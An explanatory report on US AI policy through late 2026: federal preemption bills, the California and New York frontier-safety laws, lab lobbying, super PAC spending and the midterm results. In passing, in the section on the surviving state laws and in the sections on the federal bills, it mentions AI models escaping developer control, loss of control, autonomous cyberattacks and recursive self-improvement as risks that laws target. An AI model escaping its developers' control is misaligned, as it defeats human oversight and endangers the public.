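Earlier attempts to override state AI laws offered safety advocates nothing in return. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released a draft bill that offered them something. The Great American AI Act ran to 269 pages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and impose federal duties on the largest developers.

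Under the draft, private auditors called independent verification organizations would check how developers handle risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, argues that private bodies can adapt faster than a federal regulator. State attorneys general could see the confidential findings and help enforce the law, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure."

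Accounts differed on how much state law the draft would preempt. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws the firm examined, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave such laws in place. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption.

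The sponsors gave ground on July 23 by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from putting new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors, set rules for businesses that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also describes emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed the revision but criticized it for keeping some preemption and giving whistleblowers nowhere to report violations.

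The narrower text is still a problem for safety advocates because it would stop states from regulating the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan, a Democrat, shifted again and called for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. Someone would have to decide which laws qualify, and if enough did, developers would again face different rules from state to state. Her proposal was still a large change from June, when she had put her name to a three-year freeze.

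As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act will expire when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first, and any new version will start in a Democratic House.

### What the surviving laws require

Safety advocates first sought a much tougher law than the ones that were eventually signed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers responsible for keeping their models from causing "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size instead of how people used them. A year later he signed a weaker bill, SB 53. New York's legislature passed a fairly strict RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to be more like California's law.

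| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Write one before training; be able to shut the model down fully | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
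| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban; the June 2025 version had one |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | No new protection |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

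The largest loss is the ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 1047 would have required a developer to judge whether a model was too risky to release and defend that judgment to the attorney general. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own safety standards and requires it to publish them, follow them and not lie about them, so a company with lax standards can comply. The maximum fines also fell. SB 1047's would have been at least about $10 million for any model it covered, compared with $1 million under SB 53, and the RAISE Act's were cut from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

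The big labs were already publishing safety frameworks when SB 53 passed, which helps explain why they could accept it. CSIS found the same pattern across the country through June 2026, with the most demanding state bills failing and the ones that mirrored industry practice becoming law. The industry won on the central question of who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Advocates did gain something by settling. A company that drops a published safety commitment when a rival gets ahead must now publish the change and explain it. California law also counts a model's escape from its developer's control, the movement's oldest fear, as a catastrophic risk. Developers must assess such risks in models they use only internally, whereas Biden's order had mostly asked for reports. Legislators can strengthen a weak law later, unless Congress blocks them.

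State regulation of frontier developers has started to spread, but in the lighter form that developers have found acceptable. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a transparency and accountability bill for the largest models, and Colorado cut back its broader act.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI has consistently wanted a single federal standard, but it has become more open to state laws in the meantime, as those laws have become easier to accept. It opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should set the rules. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal testers. It did not endorse SB 53, though it welcomed the finished law as a step toward a common standard. By December 2025 it had expressed support for the RAISE Act while still asking for federal legislation.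 After the alarm of September 2026, it lobbied Congress to act, both publicly and privately, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Anthropic started closer to the safety advocates. It asked for changes to SB 1047, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. Amodei called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in June 2025, and the company endorsed SB 53 that September.

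A year later, disagreements with Anthropic had stalled a Senate deal on a federal bill, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, which would make the bill stronger, but it objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions.

In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would override some state laws, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said that its preemption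 wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved after it was forced to withdraw its models in June, and it also had a commercial reason. The FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet secretary issue an emergency order and justify it at a hearing afterwards, which is much faster than persuading a judge beforehand. That speed matters if the danger is imminent, and Anthropic has said publicly that it may be.

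### Congress since September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted a rush of proposals. Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were already negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that the bill would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block some models, with a role for federal courts. These terms are closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

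Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). A Republican majority leader would have been unlikely to say so in early 2025. But by September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz said a committee could take up the bill only after the election.

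Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, introduced a year earlier. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to submit information to a new Energy Department program before deploying them. Hawley calls it "pretty modest". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

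Basu found that Democrats agreed the issue was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Some of that disagreement was already visible when Trahan released her draft in June. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut her. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that included a federal role in testing.

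AI safety then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, released a letter asking the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of AI companies and suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Van Hollen answered within days, promising mandatory independent evaluation and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026).

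Either man will need Republican votes. Hickenlooper put the new Democratic caucus at 56 seats at most, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and eleven short of overriding a Trump veto. The Sanders–Casar ban has no realistic chance of passing that Senate. A testing law might pass, but Thune, Cruz and Obernolte, the Republicans who have shown the most interest in writing one, have all wanted it to override at least some state laws.

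## Do voters and election results favor AI safety?

Members of Congress will decide on a testing law in 2027, and they can gauge public opinion from polls and the November 2026 election. The polls have consistently favored safety advocates. The election is harder to interpret because Democrats won almost everywhere, regardless of what their candidates had said about AI.

### What people want and what they vote on

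In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or push AI ahead as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Republicans were nearly as likely to choose rules as Democrats (79 percent versus 88 percent). This is better evidence than most polls on the subject because the question mentioned that rules could slow AI development, and the sponsor, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, had no obvious reason to want that answer. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a Navigator Research poll from December 2025 with a similar result, a net 48 points in favor of more regulation.

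Accelerationists could govern against public support for AI safety rules in 2025 because hardly anyone had chosen a candidate based on AI in 2024. Voters can want safety rules and still care far more about other issues, such as rent.

People also mean different things when they tell a pollster that AI worries them. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a CNN poll showing that by September 2026 more than 75 percent of respondents had fears and concerns about AI's growth. Reuters and Ipsos had asked 4,446 adults about particular fears in August 2025. Seventy-one percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 percent were concerned about the electricity it uses. A senator could address those two worries with retraining and cheaper electricity, without requiring any tests of frontier models.

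Extinction may rank last among the public's worries, but people favor delaying or banning superintelligence when a pollster asks about it. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5 percent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute is a party to the dispute, and few people would object to requiring proof of safety. Even so, a slanted question would not have reduced support for fast development to 5 percent if the public were enthusiastic.

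That October the institute also published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of modern AI, but also Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. A coalition this broad and politically divided can block legislation, as one did when the industry tried to stop state AI laws, but it is much less useful for writing a law. The statement specifies no agency, test or penalty, and signing it does not commit anyone to supporting a bill.

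### Two networks of donors

Much of the AI money in the 2026 campaign came from two networks of super PACs, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future, the accelerationists' network, started in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, as much as the Brockmans gave together, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). By the fall of 2026 the donors were having doubts. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the super PAC had raised nothing in the third quarter and that Greg Brockman had pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. The investor Ron Conway, another donor, reportedly regretted giving. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

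Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up its rival, Public First, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. In July, Public First's advocacy group began a $15 million project to build conservative support for AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. Smaller groups on the same side appeared later, including Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

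*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that both big networks mostly kept AI out of their television and digital ads. Their political professionals had tens of millions of dollars to spend and strong reasons to talk about AI, but evidently thought other subjects would move more votes.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was the first candidate Leading the Future targeted. Some of its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves immigration agents.

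By Sataua's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. According to an Intercept analysis of election filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million for and against Bores, somewhat less than Sataua's figures imply. Including other outside groups, the total passed $40 million, the most for any House primary of the cycle.

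Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, whom the district's retiring congressman had endorsed. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes, and has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, only for him to lose to a candidate with much the same position. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the super PAC said nothing to celebrate the loss. Calvin thought its leaders knew they had not caused it.

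Safety advocates can't take much comfort from the spending either. Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one in support of Bores, but he still lost. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which may be true, but as the losing candidate he had a motive to say so.

The race could still frighten other politicians away from sponsoring AI bills, whether or not the attacks caused Bores's defeat. He sponsored one, drew $8 million in attacks and lost. But in Utah the same week, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won a state Senate race after months of openly defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He had also made an issue of the super PACs' money.

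### The November results

Democrats took both chambers of Congress on November 3. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. The Senate seats include South Carolina, Texas and Kansas (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

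Estimates of how much AI groups spent on all this differ a good deal:

- Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counts $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.
- Newsweek, a few days before the election, counted more than $29 million from groups that promote AI and $21 million from groups skeptical of it.
- Axios put Leading the Future and Public First together at more than $50 million, in nearly 50 races.

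White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. This is weak evidence of a defeat for the AI industry, because most of the losing money was crypto money, over $64 million of it in the Ohio Senate race alone, and some of the AI money came from Public First.

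The races below, taken from Sataua's and White's lists, are the competitive ones in which one or both of the big AI networks had a clear stake.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | | Don Davis (D) |
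| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado 8th | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future lost three of its four races, and Public First won two of its four. The candidates' party explains these results better than the networks' positions on AI. Predicting a Democratic win in every race would have been right in six of the seven, missing only Nebraska, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. All three of Leading the Future's losing candidates were Republicans. Public First did well when it backed Democrats, and most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, where the networks backed opposing candidates,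 the Democrat backed by the accelerationists beat the safety network's candidate by five points.

South Carolina offers the best evidence that AI itself affected a result. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", built a website around the name and won by more than four points in a state that Trump had carried by about 18 in 2024. But Democrats also won the Senate race in Kansas, which Trump had carried by about 16 points and where AI groups had spent only $81,000, so a national swing toward Democrats could probably have won South Carolina without the nickname.

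Anger at the AI industry may still have made the wave bigger. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads on holding technology companies to account, and found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group, but it reasonably infers that the message tested well, since campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. Most of the ads, however, linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. One attacked Ricketts over tax breaks for Meta, so the Democrats' message on technology was used against a senator whom Public First had paid to support.

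Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat, came closer to running on AI safety itself. In October he called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed banning superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. His victory is good evidence that a candidate can take these positions and still win. It doesn't show that they won him votes, because his campaign also tied AI to jobs and affordability, and Michigan is a swing state that a Democrat could expect to win in such a year.

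### Data centers on the ballot

Voters gave their clearest verdict on data centers. Local measures to restrict or ban them won in 40 of 41 places by the most common count, which Merchant (2026) also gives in *A generative election*. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 wins out of 47, with 77 percent of about 266,000 votes for restrictions. Those votes are a tiny share of national turnout, and they came from places where people were already angry enough to put the question on the ballot. Still, Gallup had found in March that seven in ten Americans opposed data centers in their area, so opposition was not limited to the places that voted.

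The results were a win for the AI populists, and voters' anger had little to do with losing control of AI. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas who campaigned against a sales tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso said rural voters had noticed that the people "closing our schools" were giving billions to data centers. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes voters fighting "water-sucking, heat-spewing" buildings.

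The measures might still appeal to people who want to slow AI down, since developers need data centers to train models, but a town's ban can send the project to the next county. Politico, quoted by Mathis (2026) in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, expected the elections to make data centers more expensive without stopping their spread. A ban also applies equally to a data center that trains frontier models and one that stores personal photos, and it requires no safety test of either.

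Senator Josh Hawley endorsed a national moratorium on November 11. If Congress passed it, it could slow the frontier companies more than SB 53 does, at least until they built abroad, whatever its supporters' reasons. Mathis also cites exit polling in which 56 percent of voters called AI data centers a "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Voters can call several things major factors, so this doesn't show that data centers mattered more than the economy or Trump. It does suggest that an AI issue mattered to many voters for the first time.

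### Rival claims of victory

Public First claimed that the night was a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, and that is about half right. Leading the Future wanted to make politicians afraid of regulating AI, and few can be very afraid now. By October, according to Hashim and Irwin, Leading the Future was spending $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. But Public First's own record in close races was mediocre, and any success it had came from being on the Democratic side.

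Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that his party had lost ground on AI safety. He said it could win the issue by 2028 if it wrote Trump's Accord into law, which would make the companies' voluntary promises binding. The defeat gave him an opportunity to promote this proposal, but his admission carries more weight because he is a Republican loyalist with no reason to flatter safety advocates.

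In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, Huddleston and Gardner (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute sensibly distinguish AI's role in the campaign from its influence on voters' decisions and its effect on policy. AI had a large role in the campaign, but its influence on voters' decisions is uncertain outside the data center measures. The effect on policy could be large even if AI changed few votes, because politicians will act on what they believe happened.

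Leading the Future's best defense is that it put little money into close races. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended the year with just over $20 million in the bank. The crypto industry's main super PAC defended its own record after the election by saying it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, replies that such figures mean little, since the crypto super PAC won every race in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. That objection is fair if the aim is to prove that money wins elections. But members from safe seats also vote on bills, and some of Leading the Future's allies are Democrats who will now be in the majority. Moskowitz is one, and Ritchie Torres of New York, who received over $1 million from pro-AI groups, is another.

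The election left safety advocates with fewer Republican allies, and they still need Republican votes in the Senate. Public First had spent the summer and fall trying to build conservative support within the movement. Several of the Republicans it backed will not be in Congress, and those who remain have just watched Democrats attack their party over the AI industry.
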